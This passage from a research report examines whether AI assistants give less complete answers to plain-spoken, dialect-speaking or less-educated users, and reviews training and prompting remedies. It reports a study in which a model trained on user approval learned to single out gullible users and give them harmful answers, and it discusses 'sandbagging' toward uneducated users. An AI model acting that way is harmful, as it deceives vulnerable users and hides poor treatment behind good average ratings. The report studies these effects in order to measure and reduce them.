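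These differences matter less for training than they might seem to, because Yang compared scores for one answer across two versions of a prompt, while preference training compares different answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives every answer to a dialect prompt 0.4 points less, the deduction cancels out and the best solution stays the same. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found doesn't cancel out, because it affects which of two answers scores higher.

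Developers can avoid unrepresentative raters by training on users' own approval, but users, like patients, may be satisfied with an incomplete answer.

Training a model on user approval can also teach it to treat a minority of users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of these users would reward harmful answers, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and gave them harmful answers, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. These descriptions were much clearer signals than a user's wording alone, and the harm came from what the model said rather than from information it left out. But the experiment shows that a model can get a good average rating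 while treating a small group badly.

### How preference training could narrow the gap

The rule for two answers also shows how a gap could shrink. Suppose that before preference training the assistant gives the short answer to 70% of plain prompts and 50% of technical ones. Raters then apply the same standard to both, and the penalty weight is again 0.2:

| | Plain prompts | Technical prompts | Gap |
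|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers before training | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| After, if raters prefer the complete answer 60% of the time | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| After, if raters prefer the short answer 60% of the time | 95% | 88% | 6 points |

Rewarding completeness narrows the gap and improves everyone's answers. Rewarding brevity narrows it more, but only by making almost all answers short. This is *levelling down*, closing a gap by making the better-served group's answers worse. Anyone comparing models before and after training should therefore report each group's scores as well as the difference.

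Developers can also have raters penalize answers that are condescending or rely on stereotypes. This should help when the same assumption about a user makes the model both condescend and leave out information. It won't help if the model learns only to sound respectful. For example, Claude 3 Opus's mocking refusals would have been no more informative if they had been polite.

The best evidence that training can reduce unequal treatment comes from OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues compared four GPT models with earlier versions of the same models, taken after instruction tuning but before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers train a model to earn high scores. They chose 19 kinds of request, most of which had produced biased answers, and measured harmful gender stereotypes with the same name swaps and GPT-4o judge as in the rest of their study.

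Such stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the final models than in earlier versions. The final GPT-4o mini had about 8% of its earlier version's rate, and the final GPT-4 Turbo had 37%. Eloundou and colleagues note that other measures after instruction tuning may have contributed.

Better answers can reduce bias as a side effect. For example, when users named Melissa and Anthony asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

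This test measured stereotypes rather than informativeness, so it could miss a warning that one user received and another didn't. It would also give a perfect score to a chatbot that never answered anyone. The published quality ratings by user name cover only the final GPT-4o mini, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning changed the differences in quality between names.

### Compare models at each stage

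Ryan and colleagues followed open models from pretraining through instruction tuning to preference training. They had the models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

Before any further training, the models guessed correctly only 5% to 8% of the time, and accuracy differed between the dialects by about one percentage point. After training, the difference was as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during instruction tuning, which raised accuracy in one version of the Mistral model by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference training had much smaller effects, though in one model it significantly improved results only for American English.

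These results don't prove that instruction tuning created the inequality. The starting models may already have been weaker in some dialects, but they failed so often that there was little room for a difference to show. The transcripts also came from different conversations, not matched pairs. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that preference training is to blame for a gap. Accuracy improved for every group, and the gap grew because some groups gained more.

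Ryan and colleagues also found that bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the assistant trained with it. The reward model for Starling, one of the four chat models, scored 99.4% of other countries less favorably than the United States on questions containing opinions about countries. Starling itself didn't seem to acquire this bias.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, came closest to the design needed to answer this question. They wrote 287 requests, each in standard American English and several other varieties, and sent them to ten families of open models at every published training stage. They measured whether the replies adopted the user's variety, not how much information the replies gave.

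Instruction tuning and DPO made the replies more standard for everyone. OLMo 2 7B's tendency to copy a user's British spelling was 0.17 after pretraining, on a scale where 1 means that replies differ as much as the requests do. It fell to 0.12 after instruction tuning and 0.06 after DPO. The model hardly ever copied African American English, even before instruction tuning.

Kou and colleagues then measured how DPO changed the model's probabilities for two replies to each request. The replies had the same content, but one was in the user's variety of English and the other in standard English. After adjusting for how likely the replies already were, they found that DPO favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American and Singaporean English in all ten families. So training can change a model's probabilities differently for different users without any visible difference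 in its replies.

The effect was very small, and Kou and colleagues chose this analysis after registering their plan. The planned analysis found a clear effect in only two of the ten families. Whether users want replies in their own dialect is also a separate question from whether they get the information they need.

### Does a stated lack of education lower the quality of answers?

In a 2022 report, Perez and colleagues raised the suspicion that training teaches models to tell uneducated users less. They put a user biography before questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and reported worse answers for users described as "very uneducated" than for those described as "very educated". They related this "sandbagging" to models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

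In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the effect in June 2024. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either biography, but the drop was not significant. Users with little education got very slightly better results than highly educated ones.

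The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the replication used none of the original questions and instead tested arithmetic, science, common sense and logic. A model that adapts its answers to a user's apparent beliefs can do so easily when asked about a popular myth, but has no obvious way to do so when asked to add numbers. The audit by Poole-Dayan and colleagues supports this explanation, since it used TruthfulQA in the same year and found lower accuracy for less educated users. The replication shows that the effect is not general, but it isn't good evidence that the original finding was wrong.

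Neither result settles what preference training contributes. The replication tested only finished models, so it couldn't show when a difference arose. Both studies also scored answers only as right or wrong.

### A direction for expertise

If a model adjusts its answers to a user's apparent knowledge, something in its internal activity should track that knowledge. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such activity in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

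As a model processes text, each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences that an expert might use, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set for novices. They averaged a middle layer's activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

e = average activations for experts − average activations for novices

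The result, e, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score for how expert a user appears to the model is how far the activations at the end of a prompt lie along e. The score was higher when users had an occupation relevant to their question, which suggests that e captures more than confident phrasing.

They then tested whether the direction affects the answers by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of e to the activations while the model writes:

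new activations = old activations + α × e

Steering with a positive α raised the reading level of answers to questions about work, and a negative α lowered it. The measure of reading level combined the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a measure of uncommon words. In a separate hiring task, Gemma 2 2B recommended 50% of candidates without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it.

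The expertise score varied with users' race and income as well as with their education. Most of these differences didn't show up in the answers, whose reading level hardly changed with race or gender. But users who said their income was high generally got answers at a higher reading level than those who said it was low.

Fuentes and Mueller also compared the base models, which had only been through pretraining, with the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning didn't much change how the groups ranked on the expertise score. But it significantly increased the differences in reading level between adults and children, and between college graduates and people who never went to college. A difference by income also appeared. One plausible explanation is that models learn in pretraining which users seem knowledgeable, and learn afterwards to act on it.

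That would be a good explanation of how a gap arises, but the experiment supports only part of it. Reading level doesn't measure informativeness, and the researchers cut off each answer at 100 tokens (about 75 words), which is too short to judge completeness. The "instruction-tuned" models had also gone through preference training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

### Bias in judgments about other people

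Two further studies compared models before and after training, but they tested how models judge people, not how they answer them.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods. Before and after, they showed the model tweets in African American and standard English and measured which personality traits it associated with the writer of each:

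association = average of ln(probability of trait after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

They call a bias *covert* if it appears only through dialect, and *overt* if it appears when the prompt names a racial group. Preference training barely changed the overall pattern of covert bias, whichever method or dataset they used, but it changed overt bias more. Biases also changed less when instruction tuning came first, which is the usual order.

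If informativeness behaves like covert bias, preference training would do little to create or remove a gap that depends on users' wording. But a model can associate a dialect with a trait without giving speakers of that dialect worse answers, and Barnhart and colleagues didn't have the model answer the people who wrote the tweets.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found much larger changes. They had ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models choose between job candidates with known qualifications. Training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

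The percentages are large partly because the effects in the base models were small. They imply that the advantage rose from about 3% to 13% for women and from 2% to 10% for Black candidates, while the penalty for disability rose from about 3% to 8%. Training also made the models respond three to five times as strongly to qualifications. As in the word game, base models made little use of anything in the prompt, and training made them more sensitive to both relevant and irrelevant details.

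Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the training data may explain why disabled candidates fared worst. In the safety-related part of the data for OLMo 3, examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than similar examples about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on different data.

Hiring recommendations show how a model treats job candidates, not how much it explains to users. A model that favors Black candidates could give Black users either shorter or longer medical answers. The comparison also covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

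### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question combines the parts of these studies that worked. Researchers would take an open model whose developers have published every stage, such as OLMo or Tülu, and send the same matched pairs to each version. They would score the answers against content checklists without knowing which version or wording had produced them. The main result is a difference between two gaps:

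effect of preference training = gap after preference training − gap after instruction tuning

The instruction-tuned version is the right starting point because a base model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. If the gap already exists after instruction tuning, preference training didn't create it but may have changed its size.

Published versions can show when a gap changes but not what in the data changed it. For that, researchers need to start from the same instruction-tuned model and repeat preference training with different comparisons:

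| Preference data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The developer's published comparisons | Whether ordinary preference training changes the gap |
| Those, plus comparisons on unrelated subjects | Whether extra training alone changes it |
| Those, plus comparisons in which the short answer wins for plain prompts only | Whether raters' expectations about plain writers can create a gap |
| Those, plus comparisons in which the complete answer wins for every wording | Whether a uniform reward for completeness narrows it |
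| The published comparisons, judged again by raters who see only a neutral wording | How much of the change depends on raters' reactions to wording |

All the added sets should be the same size. A similar experiment on dialect by Kou and colleagues suggests that small additions may do nothing. Pairs that rewarded dialect had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the training pairs when they made up 14% of the data, but a clear effect at 33%. Only about 0.8% of the prompts in OLMo 2's original data contained recognizable dialect. If an experiment added a few hundred comparisons and found no effect, that would be weak evidence that a larger addition would have none.

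Second, identical training can produce different results by chance. At the 33% level, four runs raised the tendency to match users' dialect by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. The first run alone would have overstated the typical effect about threefold. Researchers should train each version several times and include variation between runs, as well as between questions, in their uncertainty estimates.

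Researchers can send the same pairs to both versions, so on the assumptions used earlier for comparing two gaps, they need a manageable 392 pairs to detect a change of 0.12 points. If a question's gaps before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, they need only 196.

Researchers could also adapt Kou and colleagues' test of the model's probabilities. They would write a complete and a short answer to each question, then calculate how much training changed the logarithm of each answer's probability:

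effect on completeness = (change for complete − change for short) with plain wording − (change for complete − change for short) with technical wording

A negative result means training favored completeness less for plain writers. In the first invented example, the result would be −2.0 − 4.2 = −6.3 after rounding. This test could detect a tendency too weak to appear in a few hundred answers. Kou and colleagues divide each change by the length of the reply. That is reasonable when both replies are about equally long, but it would distort the comparison here because the answers differ in length.

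Only developers can run these tests on the largest commercial assistants, because the earlier versions are not public. OpenAI had most of what it needed in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues had four models from before reinforcement learning, a large set of real prompts, and a judge that rated completeness. They could have added plain and technical versions of some prompts and scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning for core points.

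## Correct the gap when the assistant answers

Developers can try to close a gap without retraining the model, by changing its instructions or processing the user's question first. Cancer clinics have tested similar remedies since the 1990s, mostly ways of helping patients ask more questions.

### Question lists and coaching in clinics

A *question prompt list* is a sheet or booklet of questions that patients may want to ask their doctor. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 randomized trials with 2,678 patients. In the nine trials that counted questions, patients with a list asked slightly more than patients without one, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.48). The difference was 0.31 when someone explained the list or the doctor encouraged patients to use it. When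 patients only received the list, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lists didn't measurably lengthen visits, but they made patients slightly more anxious.

These results are shaky, because leaving out any one of six trials changed the conclusion about the number of questions. Some trials tested lists with instructions and others tested lists without them, so other differences between the trials may explain the contrast. Han and colleagues didn't combine any measure of how much doctors told patients, the outcome that matters most for an informativeness gap.

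Patients' recall is a better clue. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, a guideline from the Italian Medical Oncology Association, cites an earlier review that included four studies of recall. Two of them found that patients remembered more when the doctor had endorsed the list.

In a 1999 trial by Brown and colleagues, *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, 20 patients had an ordinary visit, 20 received a sheet of 17 common questions, and 20 received the sheet and coaching in how to ask. The doctor endorsed the sheet by going through every category on it near the end of the visit. This comes close to giving everyone a full explanation by default, since the doctor raises each subject even with a patient who asks nothing. According to Han and colleagues, patients didn't ask significantly more questions in this trial or in a larger one from 2001, *Promoting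 patient participation and shortening cancer consultations*, with 318 patients. But patients have less to ask about when the doctor covers a subject unprompted, so counting questions could miss the benefit.

Researchers in Detroit developed a list of questions specifically for Black patients. Simon, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021) report in *A Review of Research on Disparities* that in 109 recorded cancer visits there, Black patients asked fewer questions than white patients and brought a companion less often. Black patients, relatives, community members and cancer doctors then helped write the list, a booklet of 43 questions.

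*Randomized trial of a question prompt list to increase patient active participation* (Eggly, Hamel and colleagues, 2017) tested the booklet with 114 Black patients and 18 oncologists who were not Black. The researchers randomly assigned patients to an ordinary visit, the booklet, or the booklet and a coach, and filmed the visits. The booklet increased patients' participation without lengthening the visit. Patients who also had a coach rated the doctor's communication lower, perhaps because coaching had raised their expectations.

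Observers in Detroit also rated the doctors' communication, but the trial found no other significant effects. Simon and colleagues later also described an increase in "information exchange", which isn't in the trial's abstract. Because every patient was Black, the trial couldn't test whether the booklet narrowed a racial gap.

A later trial included white patients too and measured doctors' information-giving. Eggly, Senft and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing multilevel barriers to clinical trial participation among Black and White men*, followed 199 men with prostate cancer in Detroit and Baltimore. Only 44 became eligible for a treatment trial. Of these, 19 received a brochure with questions about such trials before their visit and 25 did not. Observers rated doctors' information-giving at 4.11 with the brochure and 4.21 without it. For Black men, the ratings were 4.05 with it and 4.39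 without it.

The brochure may still have affected one important piece of information, the invitation to join a trial. Eight of the ten Black men with the brochure received an invitation, compared with three of the ten without it. Among white men, six of nine with the brochure and 12 of 15 without it received one. If the brochure had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one among Black men about 7% of the time. The gap between Black and white men also shrank partly because a smaller share of white men received invitations, which would be levelling down if it were a real effect. Eggly and colleagues had planned for 384 patients and didn't test any of these differences for significance.

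Coaching has some support from a trial in western New York with 170 patients and 24 oncologists. Kravitz, Butow and colleagues analyzed a session before the visit in which a coach helped people with advanced cancer use a question list. Lawrence (2017) reports in *Coaching, Question Prompts Improved End-of-Life Discussions* that the session helped patients and caregivers bring up topics that concerned them. But the coached patients' doctors had also received communication training, so coaching may not account for all of the improvement.

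Overall, lists and coaching probably help patients participate a little more. The evidence that doctors then tell them more is weak.

### Offer questions, ask one, or answer in layers

An assistant can offer a question list after any answer. The person who typed the plain blood pressure question might see "Could one of my medicines be raising it?" and "Am I measuring it correctly?" and could ask either with a single tap. The list adds reading and may cause some of the worry that lists caused in clinics. Since lists seemed to work better with encouragement, a few words about why the questions matter may help.

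These offers shouldn't replace core points. When a lesbian mother asked ChatGPT how to help her depressed daughter, it offered to share practical strategies instead of including them in its answer. An assistant that knows the emergency symptoms should list them rather than suggest that the user ask about them.

Offering follow-up questions to everyone may also leave the gap unchanged. In the earlier example of a new medicine, formal writers ended with eight points after three follow-up questions, and plain writers ended with five after one. If the offer leads both groups to ask one more question, they end with nine and six, and the gap is still three points. It narrows only if plain writers accept more of the offers, so an auditor should record how often each group accepts.

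The assistant can also ask the user something. One question, such as whether she is pregnant, can change which painkiller is safe. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained small models to decide when a question is worth asking. The models corrected health misinformation in conversations with simulated users, who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they held a false belief. The rule was to ask only if:

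expected quality after asking − quality now > *c* × number of questions asked

Here *c* is the penalty for asking a question, so each further question needs a larger expected improvement. With Llama 3.1 8B on the main dataset, average quality was 0.57 without questions, 0.71 with a fixed set of questions, and 0.72 with the rule. The rule took 3.6 turns on average, compared with five for the fixed set.

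This is limited evidence for asking questions. A model judge that knew the user's literacy and beliefs rated "quality" by how well an answer suited them, so learning about the user was almost certain to raise the score. The penalty for asking questions lowered scores by no more than about 0.01, so the user's time barely counted. The rule also didn't make every model more accurate. With a Gemma model on the same dataset, the factual error rate was 0.09 with the rule and 0.02 with fixed questions.

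Real users may leave when they get a question instead of an answer. Suppose that users who reply to a clarifying question receive eight points, and that 25% of plain writers and 10% of formal writers leave without replying. If the assistant asks first, plain writers receive an average of 6.0 points and formal writers 7.2. If it gives four core points and then asks, the averages are 7.0 and 7.6. The gap falls from 1.2 points to 0.6, and both groups learn more. The assistant should give the core points first unless doing so would be unsafe without more information from the user.

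Layered answers use the same principle by putting the core points in a short first answer and the other points behind a heading or a button. Suppose everyone reads the four core points about blood pressure, while 60% of formal writers and 30% of plain writers open the three other points. Both groups then read the same core points, but formal writers read on average 3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.9 more of the other points. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the first layer well, because many people will read nothing else.

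### Tell the model to keep the content constant

The most direct remedy is to instruct the model to give everyone the same content in words that suit them. Xu and colleagues wrote such an instruction with medical experts and tested it on the 4,320 prompts in their audit. In their system prompt, written in English and Chinese, they tell the model that a user's way of writing may change the wording of an answer but not the quality of its medical content. They also tell it to answer simply worded questions with step-by-step explanations in familiar words, without dropping key facts, risks or next steps.

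The prompt also lists what to include when relevant, such as clinical thresholds, the signs that separate a minor problem from an emergency, and what to watch for or write down. It bans stock disclaimers and empty reassurance. If the model needs more information, it should usually answer first and then ask for one or two facts in a single sentence.

The table shows how the prompt changed each model's average scores, where negative numbers are improvements. The last column gives the gap between plain and technical wording before the change.

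| Model | Change in underinformative simplification | Change in lack of actionable advice | Earlier gap in simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.184 | −0.224 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −0.128 | −0.280 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.064 | −0.108 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.027 | −0.023 | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.054 | −0.055 | 0.097 |

Claude and Qwen improved by more than their earlier gaps, so the prompt was clearly worth using with them. But these are averages over all wordings. Xu and colleagues report no gap between plain and technical wording after the change, and the averages can't reveal it. For Claude, very different outcomes would produce the same published average of 2.139:

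| Possible outcome for Claude | Plain wording | Technical wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 2.398 | 2.248 | 0.150 |
| Both improved equally | 2.214 | 2.064 | 0.150 |
| Plain wording improved more | 2.139 | 2.139 | 0 |
| Only technical wording improved | 2.398 | 1.880 | 0.518 |

The second row is a reasonable guess, since most of the instructions would improve any answer. Xu and colleagues could easily check this, because they scored answers to both wordings with the prompt in place. Their original test used no system prompt, so the rule about constant content may have contributed nothing to the improvement. To find out, they should also test a system prompt that requests thresholds and next steps but doesn't mention wording.

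DeepSeek's result is less clear than its average makes it look. Its simplification score worsened in 892 of the 4,320 pairs of answers, improved in 683 and stayed the same in 2,745. Its gap would have almost disappeared if the answers to technical questions alone had become worse, another possible case of levelling down.

In one example, the prompt led DeepSeek to add emergency symptoms to an answer about hives but drop the explanation of how the body releases histamine, which the user had asked about. In another, about osteoporosis, DeepSeek gave clearer next steps but left out the bone-scan score used for diagnosis.

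Xu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek compressed its answers to comply with the prompt. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it instructs the model not to add complex explanations of mechanisms when a question is simple and low-risk. Every question in the audit was low-risk, and the checklists often required a mechanism, so a model could lose points by following the instruction closely. Omitting the histamine explanation matters less for safety than omitting a diagnostic threshold, so a developer who tries the prompt should score core points separately.

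The prompt is cheap to use. Xu and colleagues spent about $600 to $700 on model use for the whole study, or little more than a cent per answer. The larger cost is testing the prompt on each model, because an instruction that helps one can harm another.

### Rewrite the question first

Another approach changes the question rather than the assistant. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that rewrites each request before a model answers it. They started with multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. GPT-5.5 wrote three versions of each question, as a person with low literacy, an everyday user and an educated user might ask it. A fourth version kept the original wording and added expert instructions to reason carefully. GPT-5.4-mini then answered all four versions.

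| Version of the question | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Everyday user | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated user | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Expert instructions | 83.4% | 83.9% |

There was little to correct, because accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 83.4% across all versions, including the original questions (82.6%). The only significant difference was the one percentage point between the low-literacy version and the version with expert instructions (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). Those two differ in more than wording, because only the expert instructions tell the model how to reason. The three versions that differed only in wording were within half a point of each other.

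Jin and colleagues summarize such differences with a Prompt Equity Score:

score = 1 − (standard deviation of the groups' accuracy ÷ average accuracy)

Before rewriting, the five accuracies averaged 82.8% with a standard deviation of 0.34 points, so the score was 1 − 0.34 ÷ 82.8 = 0.996. After rewriting, the score was about 0.998, based on the four accuracies in the table.

The score stays near 1 because it divides a small spread by a large average. Even if the model got 85% of answers right for one group and 75% for another, the score would be 0.94. The score also changes if the auditor counts errors instead of correct answers. The same five results then average 17.2% with the same spread, which gives 0.98. A model that got half the answers wrong for every group would have a perfect score. An auditor should therefore report each group's accuracy and the difference between groups in percentage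 points.

After rewriting, the difference between the low-literacy and expert versions was half a point and no longer statistically significant. But the gap may not have closed. The interval ran from 1.8 points worse for the low-literacy version to 0.8 points better, so the gap could still be the original one point. The difference between the low-literacy and everyday versions rose slightly, from 0.3 to 0.4 points, though chance could easily explain that too.

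Rewriting the question raised accuracy for every version, probably in part because the program also adds guidance on reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy can't show what an assistant leaves out of its answers.

A greater worry is that rewriting could change the meaning of a user's question. In one of Jin and colleagues' two examples, the program turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". That was correct for the exam question, but some HIV pills contain more than one drug, so a real user who takes three pills may be taking more than three drugs. The rewritten question would present a guess as a fact, and the assistant would have no reason to check it.

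Jin and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting could alter ambiguous requests, drop relevant details or introduce unsupported interpretations, but they don't report how often this happened. Rewriting real requests is riskier than rewriting exam questions, which contain all the necessary facts and a list of possible answers. A rewrite might also remove signs of fear or a request for a short answer. If the assistant sees only the technical version, it may reply in language the user can't follow.

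A developer can reduce these risks by giving the assistant both the original and the rewrite, and telling it to trust the original if they conflict. When the original could mean two things, the assistant should ask the user which one they meant. Rewriting also adds a second model call and some delay to every answer, which is hard to justify for GPT-5.4-mini because its gap is so small. Rewriting may be more useful for an assistant that often misunderstands a dialect, as Amazon's Rufus did.

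### Build the explanation on the user's questions

In *RELAY*, Chan and colleagues required readers to ask a chatbot at least three questions about a medical study before it wrote them a personalized summary. This prevented the gap that arises when some readers ask questions and others ask none.

Readers' comprehension scores were on average 0.80 points higher than with the expert-written summaries (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Scores rose for 27 of the 50 readers and fell for 13, mostly by a single point. For the five readers whose scores fell further, some conversations seem to have led to summaries that were speculative or strayed from the main findings.

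Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could explain part of the gain. Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Here too, the average rose, but there is no proof that a gap narrowed. Neither education nor health literacy significantly predicted how much a reader gained, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. All 50 also correctly answered a question about reducing risk, so the sample may have included few people with the most to gain.

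Chan and colleagues measured the risks of personalization in separate summaries that participants didn't read. When GPT-5.2 received a list of the reader's attributes, it supplied 55% of the explanations the reader wanted, up from 33% without the list. However, excerpts from the medical literature supported 51% of its added claims, down from 64%. The added material needs checking because an assistant that explains more has more chances to be wrong.

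The form of the information also mattered. When Qwen3-4B received it as a first-person story, a model judge classified 6.5% of its summaries as introducing or reinforcing a bias about a protected group. The judge classified none that way when Qwen3-4B received a list of attributes. The other models didn't show this difference. Mistral 7B produced a few biased summaries with either form, and the two GPT models produced none.

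### Let users control stored memory

An assistant's stored memory resembles these profiles. It can include a user's kidney disease, but also a job or an identity that has nothing to do with the question. Users should be able to see what the assistant has stored, correct it, delete it, and turn memory off for a single conversation. The assistant can name any stored fact that changed its answer, so the user can object to it. Short factual entries are easier to check than a story about the user, and the results for Qwen3-4B suggest they may also be safer.

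If a user deletes memories, the assistant may miss a fact that affects safety unless the user repeats it. Control over memory also favors people who know the settings exist and have time to check them, much as question lists favor patients who read them. It also doesn't address differences caused by how users word their requests, because the model still sees that wording every time. Developers should therefore choose defaults that protect people who never open the settings. One such default would let the assistant use stored facts to add to an answer, but never to leave out a core point.

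## Correct the gap in training and check that it stays closed

A corrective prompt works only while it is in place, but retraining can change the model's default behavior. Developers can recruit different raters, reward answers for their content instead of their general appeal, train the model to treat matched pairs alike, or give more weight to the group it serves worst. Almost none of the research on these methods has measured how informative the resulting answers are.

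### Decide what counts as an improvement

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users write formally and 20% write plainly. A developer has three candidate models and knows what share of the checklist points each group receives:

| | Formal writers (80%) | Plain writers (20%) | Average | Worst-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
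| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

A developer who looks at the average will choose model 1, one who looks at the worst-served group will choose model 2, and one who looks only at the gap will choose model 3. But plain writers get no more from model 3 than from model 1, and formal writers get 0.20 less. This is levelling down, and training can easily cause it by accident, because it is easier for a model to learn to leave things out than to include the right ones.

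Model 2 also has a drawback. For every 100 users, the 80 formal writers lose a total of 4.8 compared with model 1, and the 20 plain writers gain 2.0. Choosing model 2 therefore means counting each unit gained by a plain writer as worth at least 2.4 times each unit lost by a formal writer. That is easy to defend if the gain is information about emergency symptoms and the loss is background, and hard to defend if it is the other way round. The developer should compare gains and losses separately for core points and other points.

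The worst-group rule also depends only on the lowest group score. If another model scored 0.80 for both groups, it would tie with model 2, although formal writers would be worse off than with model 2. The developer should therefore use the average score to break ties.

### Recruit raters from the groups the assistant serves

If unrepresentative raters cause a gap, the obvious remedy is to recruit raters who resemble the users. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

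The researchers then trained seven models on different groups' ratings, using equal amounts of data from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives'. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those of White liberals, so these results don't mean that Black or conservative raters produce worse models.

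How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Raters disagreed about 85% of the responses. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. Training only on responses where everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039, partly because so few responses were left. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, so the disagreements probably contained useful information.

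Adding a second training goal also weakened the effect on the first. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training for emotional awareness as well reduced it by only 0.159. The models trained for both goals showed no statistically detectable gain in emotional awareness over those trained for low toxicity alone. A developer who adds informativeness to other training goals should therefore check how results on those goals change.

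Ali and colleagues collected ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to informativeness, but didn't train on them. People in their fifties rated the responses about 41% less helpful than younger people did, so the choice of raters could also matter when training on helpfulness.

Recruiting better raters helps only so much, because raters from any group can overlook an omission. People from the groups the assistant serves can contribute more by helping to choose the core points and judging whether they could act on an answer. The developer should also test the reward model on each group's language, because results for one dialect may not apply to another. Across ten reward models, Yang found average differences from standard English of 0.44 standard deviations for Chicano English and 0.03 for Indian English.

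### Reward content instead of general appeal

A developer can replace the question "Which answer do you prefer?" with a content checklist. The steps are:

1. Write checklists for a set of training questions, and keep them separate from those in the audit.
2. Have the model write several answers to each version of a question.
3. Have a judge score each answer against the checklist and a neutral version of the question.
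4. Make the answers that score above average for their prompt more likely.

A simple reward might be:

reward = share of core points + 0.25 × share of other points − penalty for errors

The first blood pressure answer at the start of this report covers all four core points and none of the three other points, so it scores 1.00. The vague answer covers no core points and two of the other three, so it scores 0.17. A rater who values warmth might well prefer the vague answer.

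This reward is expensive because experts have to write the checklists. It also suits only questions with known answers, so developers would have to combine it with ordinary preference training for everything else. The model will also learn to exploit any weakness in the judge, such as giving full credit for vague mentions.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, came closest to training for equal informativeness. They took real questions about jobs and investments, made a male and a female version of each, and trained a small Llama model with this reward:

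reward = α × information in the answer + β × similarity of information between the two versions

The weights α and β add up to 1. The idea is sound, but Shannon entropy, as used here, is an unsound measure of information because it depends only on how often each symbol appears in the text. Shuffling the words of an answer into nonsense would leave its score unchanged.

For job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. If entropy did measure informativeness, this would be levelling down, because the women's average fell to match the men's. But there may have been no gap to close, since the original difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). Of the 51 questions Prabhune and colleagues report individually, three showed a significant difference between men and women before training and two did afterwards, about as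 many as chance would produce.

### Train on matched pairs

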